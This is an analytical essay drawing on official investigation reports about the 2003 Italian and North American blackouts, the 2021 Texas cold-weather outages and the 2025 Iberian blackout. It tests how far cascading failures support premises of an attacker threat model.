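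The same study also compared five network layouts under a simple contagion model and under the power-flow model. Both models ranked the layouts nearly identically from most to least robust, so topology does capture some of what makes a grid robust. But as the initial failure grew, robustness declined more gradually in the power-flow model, without the sharp transition seen in the contagion model. The researchers suggest that the gradual decline may come from averaging over many abrupt collapses, each at a different point.

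*Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues, 2015), by contrast, presents a more detailed model that predicts much larger cascades than simpler models do. It distinguishes power plants, transmission substations, distribution substations, control centres and relay nodes, but it doesn't calculate power flows. It also assumes that a grid node fails when it loses its control centre and that a communication node fails when it loses grid power, which is close to the case that Korkali and colleagues call unrealistic. The disagreement thus comes mostly from the assumption about what happens when a grid node loses contact with its control centre. For accidental failures, the widespread use of batteries favours Korkali and colleagues. Their result is much less informative about an attacker who controls the communication network instead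 of merely disabling it, and they note that automation may let a cyberattack reach more components.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

The usual real-world example of feedback between power and communications is the blackout that hit nearly all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Buldyrev and colleagues open their *Nature* paper with it, writing that the shutdown of power stations caused communication nodes to fail, which shut down more power stations. Sturaro and colleagues and many others repeat the account. The *Nature* paper's source for it is a modelling study. The paper's illustration of the cascade uses the real locations of power stations and internet servers, but Buldyrev and colleagues assumed the dependencies by linking each server to the nearest station.

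The official investigation by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gives a different account in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, Italy was importing about a quarter of the power it was using. At 3:01 a heavily loaded line in Switzerland sagged too close to a tree, and the resulting discharge disconnected it. Operators tried to reconnect the line, but an automatic device prevented them because the phase angles at the line's two ends were too far apart. A second Swiss line took over much of the load, leaving it with an overload it could sustain for only about 15 minutes.

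The Swiss coordination centre, which had one operator on duty, phoned the Italian operator at 3:11 and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. Italy did so within ten minutes, but the cut was too small. At 3:25 the second line also touched a tree. The remaining connections overloaded, and about 12 seconds later Italy was cut off from the rest of Europe.

Italy's grid might still have survived on its own. Automatic countermeasures disconnected about 10,900 megawatts of demand, far more than the roughly 6,600 lost in imports. But the voltage in the north had fallen very low during those 12 seconds, and generators were disconnecting too. By the end, the country had lost about 14,200 megawatts of supply. The remaining generators and a natural drop in demand made up another 1,400 megawatts, leaving a gap of about 1,900. The system collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. *The Italian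 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) likewise attributes the collapse to the sudden loss of imports and insufficient load shedding.

Nothing in this sequence depends on a failure of the communication network. UCTE attributed the shutdowns of 62 thermal generating units to electrical or mechanical causes, such as low voltage, overheated exhaust gas and relays reacting to the falling frequency. Two and a half minutes would also be a very short time for a power cut to drain backup batteries.

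From 6:31, more than three hours after the collapse, the national control centre in Rome lost its data from the area around Florence and north of Rome, and later from Naples and Palermo, because a telecommunications network was unavailable. UCTE judged that the first loss had little effect on restoration time, but that the later ones further complicated restoration in the south. The blackout itself probably disabled the telecommunications network, which would be a kind of feedback. But it slowed the recovery, and as Korkali and colleagues point out, lengthening a blackout is different from spreading it over a wider area. The Italian blackout is therefore good evidence of a cascade inside one grid, but weak evidence of the back-and-forth collapse in the percolation models.

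### What makes a particular cascade hard to predict

UCTE concluded that its members, given the state of the art and their own experience, could not have foreseen the instability that kept Italy's grid from running on its own after it separated from the rest of Europe in 2003. In May 1993, a similar series of line failures had separated most of Italy from the European grid with a shortage of 4,100 megawatts, and the emergency plan had stabilized the system. UCTE attributes the different outcome in 2003 to the low voltage and loss of synchronism that accompanied the separation. Such problems were already familiar in the United States and the former Soviet grid, where power also travels long distances, so looking at experience there might have prompted a warning. The operators expected their defences to work, even though they had far better information than an outsider would have.

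Grid companies predict single failures well. They operate under the N-1 rule, which says that the loss of any one component must not endanger the rest, and they check this by simulation. UCTE found that the system met this rule just before the first Swiss line failed. Korkali and colleagues describe the technology for modelling long sequences of failures as not mature. One reason is the number of possible combinations. The Polish model has 2,886 lines and transformers, which can fail in about 4 million different pairs and 4 billion sets of three. Computers can simulate many of these, but the accuracy of the results depends on the model. In the 2014 preprint, Korkali and colleagues warn that the DC power-flow model becomes particularly inaccurate for very large cascades, which matter most to the threat model.

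Hidden faults add to the uncertainty because some defects appear only under stress. About 15% of the 1,300 relays that should have shed load in Italy did not work normally. Of 31 attempts to keep a thermal unit running by having it supply only its own equipment, eight succeeded. Two badly chosen relay settings also disconnected five generators too early. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared several blackouts from around that time and found a common pattern, in which a trivial event such as contact with a tree combined with other problems, such as out-of-service equipment.

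The state of the grid also changes from hour to hour. Italy had designed its load shedding for times of peak demand. At 3 a.m., customers whom the plan could not cut off made up a larger share of household demand, so less demand could be shed than in the daytime. UCTE's members already exchanged forecasts of the next day's flows, but the association warned that actual flows could differ significantly because of incidents, late changes in trade and errors in predicting demand.

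Operators' choices may be the hardest part to foresee. Under its checklist for the loss of the first line, the Swiss operator was supposed to ask Italy to shut down the pumps that were using about 3,500 megawatts to store water for its hydroelectric plants. Italian operators could have stopped them within about five minutes, and UCTE concluded that this would have been enough to make the system secure again. The Swiss operator instead asked for a reduction of 300 megawatts. The Swiss later maintained that they had mentioned the failed line and the overload on the phone, but the Italians remembered only the request for a reduction, and neither side gave the investigators a recording.

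Even the official bodies did not agree on one explanation of the blackout. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy (SFOE) said that UCTE's interim report had identified only the trigger, and that the Italian operator had reacted too slowly. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), could not agree with the SFOE on how to organise a joint investigation and went ahead without it. The dispute was partly about blame, and the physical sequence was never much in doubt. But someone whose plan relied on the operators' reactions would have had to predict a decision that the participants could not agree on afterwards.

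Even grid operators have incomplete data. In 2003, the Italian operator received live measurements from the most important Swiss lines, but it knew less about the Swiss network than about its own. After the collapse, its control room did not immediately know the cause and first had to rule out a blackout of the whole continent. Operators have since exchanged more data, as UCTE's report recommended, so forecasts are probably better now, though this mainly helps the companies that hold the data.

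### Whether a fair chance is enough

An attacker may not care which lines fail or which cities go dark. A plan with a one in three chance of blacking out a large region would be dangerous, and it would not require an exact forecast. Some evidence supports this view. Hines and colleagues found that topological measures get the general trends right, and that deliberately chosen failures cause larger blackouts on average than random ones. Korkali and colleagues found that physics-based models give estimates of blackout risk that fit the historical record well. Estimating the odds is much easier than predicting a single event, just as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

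These results depend on conditions that an attacker might not meet. Hines and colleagues obtained their planning data through a US government procedure for sensitive infrastructure information, with the actual locations removed. They also started with large failures, removing ten nodes from areas of 336 to 1,473 nodes. Even when they picked the ten at random, the average blackout cut off 20% of demand. An attacker who could disable that much equipment at once would have less need for a good forecast. Odds are also more useful to someone who can try many times, and a failed attack on a grid would alert the defenders. After the Italian blackout, the countries involved reduced the permitted imports, changed some protection equipment and trained operators together, so a forecast based on the old arrangements would soon have been out of date.

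An attacker who only wants a large blackout has little need to predict which of many possible cascades will occur. The compound attack in the threat model requires a more specific forecast if a later stage relies on a particular area losing power or on operators taking a particular step, and cascade models provide that kind of forecast least reliably. Simulated blackout sizes also leave out how long the power stays off. After Italy's 2003 blackout, operators restored half of the demand in six and a half hours and 99% in fifteen. The speed of restoration depended on the staff they sent to substations, the plants that were able to restart and the links to neighbouring countries. The evidence makes it credible that a well-informed attacker could expect to cause some large blackout, but gives little support to the idea that the attacker could choose its course or duration in advance.

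## What the investigation of the 2003 blackout found

The largest blackout in North American history began shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, about six weeks before Italy's. It affected around 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

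The U.S. and Canadian governments began a joint investigation the day after the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from grid recordings, telephone transcripts and simulations. The blackout is the best-documented case supporting the threat model's first premise, that damage can spread far beyond the event that started it.

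### An ordinary afternoon in Ohio

The blackout started in northern Ohio, in the territory of the power company FirstEnergy. The day was hot, but demand there peaked at 12,165 megawatts, well below the record of 13,299. Simulations showed that at 3:05 p.m., just before the first important line failed, the system could have withstood any one of more than 800 failures, including the loss of that line. The investigators concluded that no electrical condition before 3:05 had caused the blackout. But FirstEnergy was operating at the edge of the industry's standards without knowing it, because it had never done the studies that would have shown how unstable the voltage around Cleveland and Akron could become.

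Two earlier mishaps affected later events. Around 12:15, a monitoring program gave bad results at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw grid reliability in the region. An analyst corrected the data, forgot to switch the program's automatic mode back on, and went to lunch. A second data error then kept the program from working properly until 4:04. At 1:31, a large generating unit near Cleveland shut itself down while its operator was trying to get more voltage support from it. According to the simulations, with that unit running, the system could have lost its first line and still withstood another failure.

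Shortly after 2:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. Operators relied on it to tell them when equipment changed state, and nothing was set up to warn them if the alarms stopped. The main computer running the software failed at 2:41. A backup took over, but the stalled program transferred to it, and it failed 13 minutes later. The company's IT staff received automatic pages and restarted the main computer by 3:08. They believed they had solved the problem but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working, and the operators continued to assume that no alarms meant no problems.

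Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines disconnected after short-circuiting through trees that had grown too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, so none was overloaded. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy cleared trees from around its lines every five years, which was common in the industry, but a study for the investigation found this inadequate.

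### What the operators knew

Most of FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring organisations, so they could see some of what FirstEnergy's own operators were missing, and they telephoned repeatedly. At 2:32, American Electric Power (AEP), one of these neighbours, asked about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had seen no alarm and did not pursue the question. AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from the site, but a minute later it decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke".

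From about 3:35, a nuclear plant and other callers reported voltage spikes. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a problem, but thought it was on someone else's system. At 3:42, one of them told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating. A tree-trimming crew that had seen one of the lines short-circuit reported it at 3:45 but named the wrong line, which added to the confusion. As late as 3:56, when the neighbouring grid operator PJM warned of a serious overload, a FirstEnergy operator concluded that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

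The investigators blamed this partly on how the control room worked. It had no wall map of the grid, some operators sat across the hall from others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. None had trained for emergencies on a simulator.

Meanwhile, the smaller lines were taking on power that the main lines could no longer carry. At 3:39 they began to sag into objects beneath them, and sixteen eventually failed, blacking out Akron and nearby areas. Load shedding was the only remedy left. The simulations indicated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of the demand around Cleveland and Akron, before 4:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. But according to another passage in the report, it may have been too late even by 3:46. FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding scheme for this kind of emergency and did not try to shed load manually.

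### Seven minutes

At 4:05:57, a protective relay disconnected the last main line into northern Ohio from the south-east, which was carrying over 120% of its rated load. For the next three minutes, the grid stabilized after each further loss. At about 4:09, two more main lines failed within eight seconds of each other, and from 4:10:36 the failures came too quickly for anyone to follow.

With the southern and western routes gone, power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to come around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 megawatts, then reversed to 2,100 megawatts about a second later. These swings disconnected the lines between regions. By 4:10:45, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation of its own, and it soon broke into smaller pieces, most of which went dark. By 4:13,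 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

Relays disconnected many lines that had no fault. The relays involved divide a line's voltage by its current, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. Some also serve as backups, responding to distant short circuits that another relay has missed. A heavily overloaded line with low voltage can give a backup relay the same reading as a distant short circuit. A relay disconnected the line at 4:05:57 for this reason, and relays disconnected another thirteen important lines in the same way in less than five minutes.

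All of these relays worked as their owners had set them. The investigators found that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it. An overloaded line can take 20 or 30 minutes to sag into an object below it, and one in Ohio had lasted about 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal load. If the relays had left the lines connected, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to notice the problem and shed load.

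Many generators disconnected too soon. Some did so as protection against conditions that did not justify it, and others shut down before automatic load shedding could balance supply and demand. New York shed more than 10,600 megawatts of load and Ontario 7,800, but New York City and most of Ontario still went dark. The owners of 40% of the generators that disconnected during or after the cascade gave no useful information about why, so this part of the explanation is incomplete.

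### Why some areas stayed up

The swings weakened with distance, and the denser high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed what reached them. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces, which had been exporting power just before, separated from New York with nearly enough generation for their own customers. Over the next half hour, their operators started reserve plants and cut off about 500 megawatts of demand by hand to keep the voltage from collapsing. Québec lost only a small area because its links to its neighbours use direct current, which does not pass on swings in frequency.

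In western New York, large hydroelectric plants kept supplying about 5,700 megawatts of demand, and this area became the base for restoration in both New York and Ontario. The relays also helped restoration by disconnecting generators before the swings could damage them, which left most of the plants fit to restart.

The investigators also considered whether a region could have protected itself by cutting its links to its neighbours in advance. They found no way to do this, because separation can itself set off dangerous swings and no signal that day would have given enough warning.

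### The causes and the question of an attack

The report names four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand the weaknesses of the company's system.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that the system was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines.
- The organisations overseeing the regional grid did not provide effective help in diagnosing the problem.

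The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, identified seven violations of them. Its technical report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, lists factors the 2003 blackout shared with those of 1965 and July 1996, including power lines touching trees, poorly trained operators and control rooms where staff could not see what was happening.

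On the day of the blackout, before anyone knew the cause, NERC's *August 14 2003 Power Outages* (2003) said that the outages did not appear to be terrorism. The Task Force's security working group later investigated and found no evidence that malicious actors had caused or contributed to the blackout.

### What the case means for the threat model

The blackout started small, with three trees and a stalled program, and cut power to 50 million people, so it strongly supports the first premise within a single grid. It is weaker evidence about failures that cross between infrastructures. New York's subway stopped, and some areas lost water pressure because their pumps had no power, but these were direct effects of the power cut. The investigators describe no failure in another infrastructure that fed back into the grid and spread the blackout further, as happens in the two-network models.

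The failures were purely a cascade only in the last part of the afternoon. The earlier loss of three lines to overgrown trees was a common-cause failure. The alarm failure was an escalating failure, because it kept the people who could have responded from seeing those losses, though it did not cause them. An attack that relied on cascading alone would have lacked much of what made the blackout possible.

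The blackout also gives little support to the second premise, that an attacker can foresee how a failure will spread. The investigators had recordings from across the region, specialists from several grid organisations and months to work. Their simulation divided each second into 240 steps and matched the recorded events closely, but when the report came out it had reached only 4:10:40 p.m. More than four-fifths of the lost generators disconnected after that. The report gives its best hypotheses for the later events and warns that they may never be fully proven.

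Two earlier disturbances show the same difficulty. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the blackout that followed affected two million people across the western states. The next day, a similar disturbance began under similar conditions, but an operator contained it by manually shedding load. Nobody could have known from the state of the grid alone which day would end in a large blackout.

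Nobody planned the 2003 blackout, and it depended on several lapses that had little to do with one another. The analyst's forgotten switch was unrelated to the trees, the stalled alarms or the generator that shut down. However, the report traces the causes to long-standing institutional failures. A company that neglects its trees may well neglect its software and training too, so such lapses probably coincide more often than they would if they were independent. An attacker might also cause a lapse on purpose. The 2003 record doesn't show whether that would work, because everyone involved was trying to keep the power on.

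As for the fifth premise, the harm was serious but not catastrophic. The report puts the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion, and Canada's economic output fell by 0.7% that August. Later estimates put the death toll at almost 100.

### Mandatory standards and their record

In 2003, NERC's rules were voluntary. NERC found seven violations but could not punish any of them, and the companies subject to its rules also voted on them. The Task Force thought that clear, compulsory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. Its main recommendations, as quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, were to make the standards enforceable, with penalties, and to give NERC funding that would make it independent of the companies it oversees.

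Congress acted on the first of these in 2005 by passing the necessary law. NERC became the official reliability organisation in July 2006, and compliance with its standards became mandatory in June 2007, according to Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, had already ordered FirstEnergy to pay for an independent study of the grid in its home state, according to FERC's *Power Blackout*.

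It is hard to measure how much the standards have helped, because very large blackouts are too rare for a few years without one to prove anything. The standards did not prevent the Texas outages of 2021, which began with extreme cold. But a review by FERC and NERC found improved preparation and coordination during the severe cold of early 2026. Unplanned power-plant outages fell sharply, and power transfers between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts, according to Howland's *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (2026).

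The rules have been slower to cover data centres, a new kind of customer. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia using 3.8 gigawatts disconnected from the grid, the largest such event in PJM's history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Losing that much demand at once unbalances a grid, so PJM is considering rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, much as investigators in 2003 wanted generators to do.

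FERC had recognised the gap a few days earlier, when it ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By mid-October, the draft covered sites of 50 megawatts or more but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

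## What the investigation of the 2021 Texas outages found

In February 2021, a long cold spell knocked out much of the power supply in Texas. For nearly three days the grid operator had to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid, and some of those cuts stopped power to equipment that supplied gas to power stations. Failures passed in both directions between gas and electricity, whereas the 2003 blackouts spread almost entirely within power grids, so Texas is a better test of how much damage such feedback does.

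The operator was ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. FERC, NERC and the regional bodies that work with NERC assigned more than 50 specialists to the investigation, and FERC and NERC published its final report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), that November. Many of its figures cover a wider region, because the cold also hit two neighbouring grids. Across that region, 1,045 generating units shut down, lost output or failed to start, 4,124 times in all. At their worst points, the three grid operators shed a combined 23,418 megawatts of load, 20,000 of it in ERCOT, in the largest deliberate power cut in US history.

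### How gas and electricity depend on each other

About half of ERCOT's generating capacity runs on natural gas. The gas flows from wells through small gathering lines to processing plants, then by pipeline to power stations. Many wells and processing plants run on electricity from the grid, so the gas and power systems depend on each other. Pipelines are less vulnerable to power cuts because most of their compressors burn gas and their major sites have backup power. The investigators found only four cases in which a power cut at a compressor station reduced the flow of gas.

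Cold weather strains the gas and electricity systems at the same time. Gas wells also produce water, which can freeze and block the equipment. Many southern power stations are built in the open air so that they don't overheat in summer, which leaves their pipes and instruments exposed in winter. People also turn up their heating, which raises demand for both gas and electricity.

When gas is short, contracts and emergency rules decide who gets it. Texas puts homes and hospitals first, and on 12 February the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's gas industry, moved power stations that serve homes up to second place. Many power companies had bought gas on cheaper terms that let the supplier or pipeline interrupt delivery. Only 29% of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport.

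### The loop

Gas production began to fall around 7 February as wells froze and companies shut others to protect them. Ice also stopped wind turbines. By 13 February, gas-fired plants in ERCOT's area had lost more than 4,000 megawatts of output for lack of fuel, but enough generation was still running to meet demand.

On the evening of 14 February, ERCOT's demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. From about 10 p.m., generators failed much faster, and ERCOT lost roughly another 6,000 megawatts of generation in three hours, more than half of it to freezing. It could import at most 1,220 megawatts, because the Texas grid has only a few small links to its neighbours. The two neighbouring operators together imported nearly 13,000 megawatts, which is a large part of why they shed so little load.

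ERCOT ordered the first cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. It decided how much load to shed, but local utilities chose which circuits to switch off. They spared hospitals, police stations and other customers registered as critical. Gas companies could also register by notifying their utility, but most of the gas producers and processors the investigators surveyed had no such protection. The state's application form had said that it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying.

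Some gas facilities therefore lost power and produced or processed less gas. Less gas reached the power stations, which worsened the generation shortage that had made the cuts necessary. ERCOT had not expected this, and the investigators attributed that to ERCOT not carrying out the cuts itself. On 17 February, Texas gas production was 70% below its January average.

The loop was already known from 2011, when a cold spell also led to load shedding in Texas. The official report on that event listed the power cuts among three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads. A reader of that report could have predicted the direction of the effect ten years in advance, which gives some support to the premise that an attacker can foresee how failures spread. Predicting its size would have been much harder. Even with data from producers, processors and pipelines, the investigators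 could not determine how much gas production was lost because of the load shedding.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Load shedding also saved the grid. In the early hours of 15 February, generators were failing faster than ERCOT could disconnect customers, and the frequency kept falling. At 1:51 a.m. it fell so low that, if it had not recovered within nine minutes, protective relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, potentially blacking out the whole ERCOT grid.

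The frequency stayed below that level for four minutes and 23 seconds. Between 1:50 and 2:00, ERCOT ordered another 8,500 megawatts of cuts, bringing the total to 10,500, and soon after 2 a.m. the frequency was back to normal. The investigators called these the most dangerous minutes in ERCOT's history. They did not determine how far a blackout would have spread if the automatic load shedding had also started, because that would have required a detailed simulation.

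The cuts grew to 20,000 megawatts by that evening, too much for utilities to rotate the outages as they normally would so that nobody is without power for long. They had to spare critical customers and keep circuits carrying at least a quarter of demand in reserve for automatic load shedding, which left few circuits to switch between. Some people had no power for as long as four days.

Load shedding may have prevented the whole grid from failing within minutes, which would also have cut power to the same gas facilities, so it did not cause the disaster. It did reduce the gas supply because the utilities cut power to circuits that served gas facilities, which they could have avoided with a better list of circuits.

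### How much was cascade and how much was cold

The investigators sorted failures by their physical causes. Those causes correspond fairly well to the distinction between common-cause and cascading failure.

| What failed | Cause | Share | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating units | Freezing | 44.2% | Common cause |
| Generating units | Mechanical or electrical faults, which rose as temperatures fell | 21.1% | Mostly common cause |
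| Generating units | Shortage of gas | 27.3% | Cascade from gas to power |
| Generating units | Problems with other fuels | 4% | Mixed |
| Gas production | Freezing and other weather effects | 58% | Common cause |
| Gas production | Loss of electricity | 21.5% or 23.5% | Cascade from power to gas, plus storm damage to power lines |

The shares for generating units cover outages across the region, and the investigators gave both figures for the loss of electricity. By this count, the cold directly caused about two-thirds of the generator failures. Much of the rest came from a cascade that began in the gas system, mainly with frozen wells.

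The feedback loop, in which power cuts reduced the gas supply and so caused further power cuts, accounted for a smaller share of generator failures. Gas shortages caused a little over a quarter of these failures, and loss of electricity caused between a fifth and a quarter of the lost gas production. Multiplying the two shares gives about 6%. This is a rough estimate, since a given loss of gas does not disable a fixed number of power stations. It also overstates the effect of load shedding, because some of the power was lost when ice and wind brought down lines.

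The figures for Texas alone also suggest that the loop played a minor role. When ERCOT's outages peaked on the afternoon of 15 February, freezing accounted for about 65% of the capacity lost to unplanned outages, and fuel problems for less than 10%. Fuel problems had taken out 2,435 megawatts at midnight, before the load shedding, and 6,746 by 5 p.m. the next day. Even if load shedding caused that entire increase, it took out only about 4,300 megawatts, while freezing took out another 12,400 in the first twelve hours alone. The loop's share may have grown later, because gas production did not reach its lowest point until 17 February.

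The timing also fits, since 60% of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems already had them before ERCOT shed any load.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a threat model in which feedback causes most of the damage. Feedback did occur in Texas, but unlike the runaway feedback in the percolation models, it was too weak to sustain itself, and most of the damage came from outside the loop. An attacker relying on the same loop would have had to supply a shock comparable to the cold. The case supports a more modest version of the first premise, because failures spread between gas and power in both directions, and then to water. One city that lost its gas supply had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps.

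### The death toll

The final official count was 246 deaths, up from the 210 known when the investigators wrote their report. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 people died of injuries from extreme cold, 25 from existing illnesses that got worse, for example because they missed dialysis, and 22 on dangerous roads. Carbon monoxide killed 19, fires killed 10, and falls and other injuries killed nine. Some of these people, such as those who died on the roads, would probably have died even if the power had stayed on.

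The true death toll may be much higher. The state identified deaths through death certificates, official forms and informal reports that it verified. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that experts thought a complete count might be impossible, and that a BuzzFeed investigation had put the toll at four or five times the official count of 151 at the time. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie cites an estimate of more than 700.

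The investigators found that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. News reports, such as Reporting Texas (2026), give the same figure for homes, which would mean far more people. Cities told over 14 million people to boil their water because pipes had burst and pumps had lost power. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. Fewer people lost power than in the 2003 blackout, but the harm was far worse because the outages came in freezing weather. The Texas outages are the strongest evidence so far that infrastructure failures can do catastrophic harm, although the power was back within days.

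### Protecting gas facilities and preparing for winter

Breaking the loop was fairly simple in principle, since utilities only needed to know which gas facilities to spare. The Railroad Commission rewrote its form in 2021 to plainly cover gas production and processing. In June, Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which ordered state agencies and ERCOT to map the supply chain behind the state's electricity and set rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only facilities prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify, because sending power to a frozen well does little good.

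The investigators recommended that NERC's mandatory standards require similar protection during both manual and automatic load shedding. They also recommended that grid operators stop counting on critical gas facilities to reduce their electricity use in an emergency. Operators pay some large customers to do this, but a gas facility that took part would cause the same problem as one that lost power in load shedding.

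Winter preparation mattered more, because freezing caused most of the damage. FERC and NERC had recommended precautions after the 2011 cold spell, but power companies did not have to follow them. In 2021, 26 units in ERCOT's area still had no winter plan. About 82% of the ERCOT companies that had declared themselves ready for winter still had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. Across the region, 81% of freezing failures happened at temperatures the unit was designed to withstand, partly because wind and ice add to the effect of cold. FERC and NERC concluded that protecting a few kinds of equipment, mainly instruments and turbine blades, could have prevented about two-thirds of the capacity losses from freezing in ERCOT.

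Senate Bill 3 required Texas generators to prepare for winter and undergo inspections, along with gas facilities that the state had identified as important to the power supply. A state rule in October 2021 gave generators until 1 December to protect vulnerable equipment and fix what had failed the previous winter. FERC had approved national standards in August that required every generator to have a cold-weather plan, but they would not take effect until April 2023. The investigators thought these standards were too weak, since a company could comply by writing a plan without installing any particular protection, and recommended stricter ones.

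Joint planning has been the hardest reform. The Texas law set up a council of regulators, ERCOT and the gas and power industries, and required load-shedding drills every summer and winter. Nationally, the reliability of the gas system depended largely on voluntary effort, unlike the reliability of the grid. The investigators noted that no single federal agency seemed responsible for the reliability of the whole pipeline system. FERC had tried to improve coordination after 2011, for example by explicitly allowing pipelines and power companies to share confidential operating information, but much of the 2012 debate over gas contracts continued in 2021. The investigators could only propose another forum to work on the problem.

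### Later winter storms

The Texas grid has since met higher winter demand than it did in 2021. Demand reached 74,525 megawatts during a storm in December 2022 and 78,349 megawatts during another in January 2024, according to ERCOT (2026).

Winter Storm Fern, from 23 to 27 January 2026, was the most informative test. Cold affected the whole ERCOT area, and snow and ice covered its northern half. ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) reported enough generation to meet demand throughout. Falling tree limbs caused some local outages, but there was no systemwide blackout. ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026) ranks Fern as the third most severe of the six winter storms it has evaluated since 2021, yet forced outages took out a smaller share of dispatchable capacity (plants that can run on demand) than in any of the other five.

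That is good evidence that winter preparation works, but the comparison with 2021 overstates the reforms' effect. The 2021 freeze was colder, longer and more uniform across the state, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas’ Grid Holds Up During Winter Weather*. Power plants still lost a great deal of output during Fern. More than 26,000 megawatts were offline on the Monday, over 14,000 of them from wind and solar and 11,000 from fossil fuels. The grid had also changed in ways unrelated to the winter rules. ERCOT (2026) credits a new market design that makes better use of batteries, extra fuel stored at some power stations, and closer coordination with state agencies. Backup fuel directly affects the loop, because a plant with its own supply can run for a while when gas runs short.

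Gas supply seems to have held up too, though the evidence is indirect and national. According to Wood Mackenzie, gas-fired plants in the 48 contiguous states generated 25% more electricity on Sunday 25 January than a week earlier. They could not have done that with a severe fuel shortage. It is still unknown whether the loop is gone, because ERCOT did not have to shed load during Fern, so the storm did not test whether utilities would now spare the right gas facilities.

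## When a protective response makes the failure worse

The third premise of the threat model is that an attacker can foresee the defenders' countermeasures and make them worsen the failure. Countermeasures have worsened failures before. In 2003, relays that worked as their owners had set them spread the North American blackout, and in 2021, load shedding in Texas cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power stations. Nobody planned either outcome, so these cases don't show that an attacker could foresee and exploit such a response.

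### Side effects, accepted costs and planned reactions

A response has a harmful side effect when it does its job but makes something else worse, in a way the responders did not expect or underestimated. An accepted harm, by contrast, is one that responders knowingly cause to avoid something worse, as when a town floods farmland to save its centre. In the threat model, an attacker anticipates the defenders' response and designs the attack so that this response does part of the damage.

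The three cases differ in who foresees the harm. Nobody foresees a side effect, defenders foresee a harm they accept, and the attacker foresees the harm in the threat model. An attacker could in principle count on either of the first two kinds of harm, so examples of both show that protective responses can cause harm an attacker could use.

These cases don't show that anyone has deliberately used a protective response to make a failure worse. Investigators can usually establish a side effect from recordings of the event, but to show that an attacker counted on it, they need evidence of what the attacker knew and intended beforehand. For example, queues at filling stations look the same whether criminals planned the fuel shortage or caused it by accident.

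### The measures taken before the Iberian blackout

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, some for about 16 hours. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. That June, Spain's government ruled out a cyberattack. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators and published their conclusions in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The panel's leaders were from Austria and Hungary, whose grids had not been affected.

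Operators have to keep voltage, like frequency, within a range. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that does no useful work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in the equipment. Excess reactive power raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. A high-voltage line that carries little power produces more reactive power than it uses, so a lightly loaded grid tends toward high voltage.

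In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, mainly affected Spain and Portugal. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against each other. Growing oscillations can pull a grid apart, so the Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had already agreed on. They cut Spain's exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that they also changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries.

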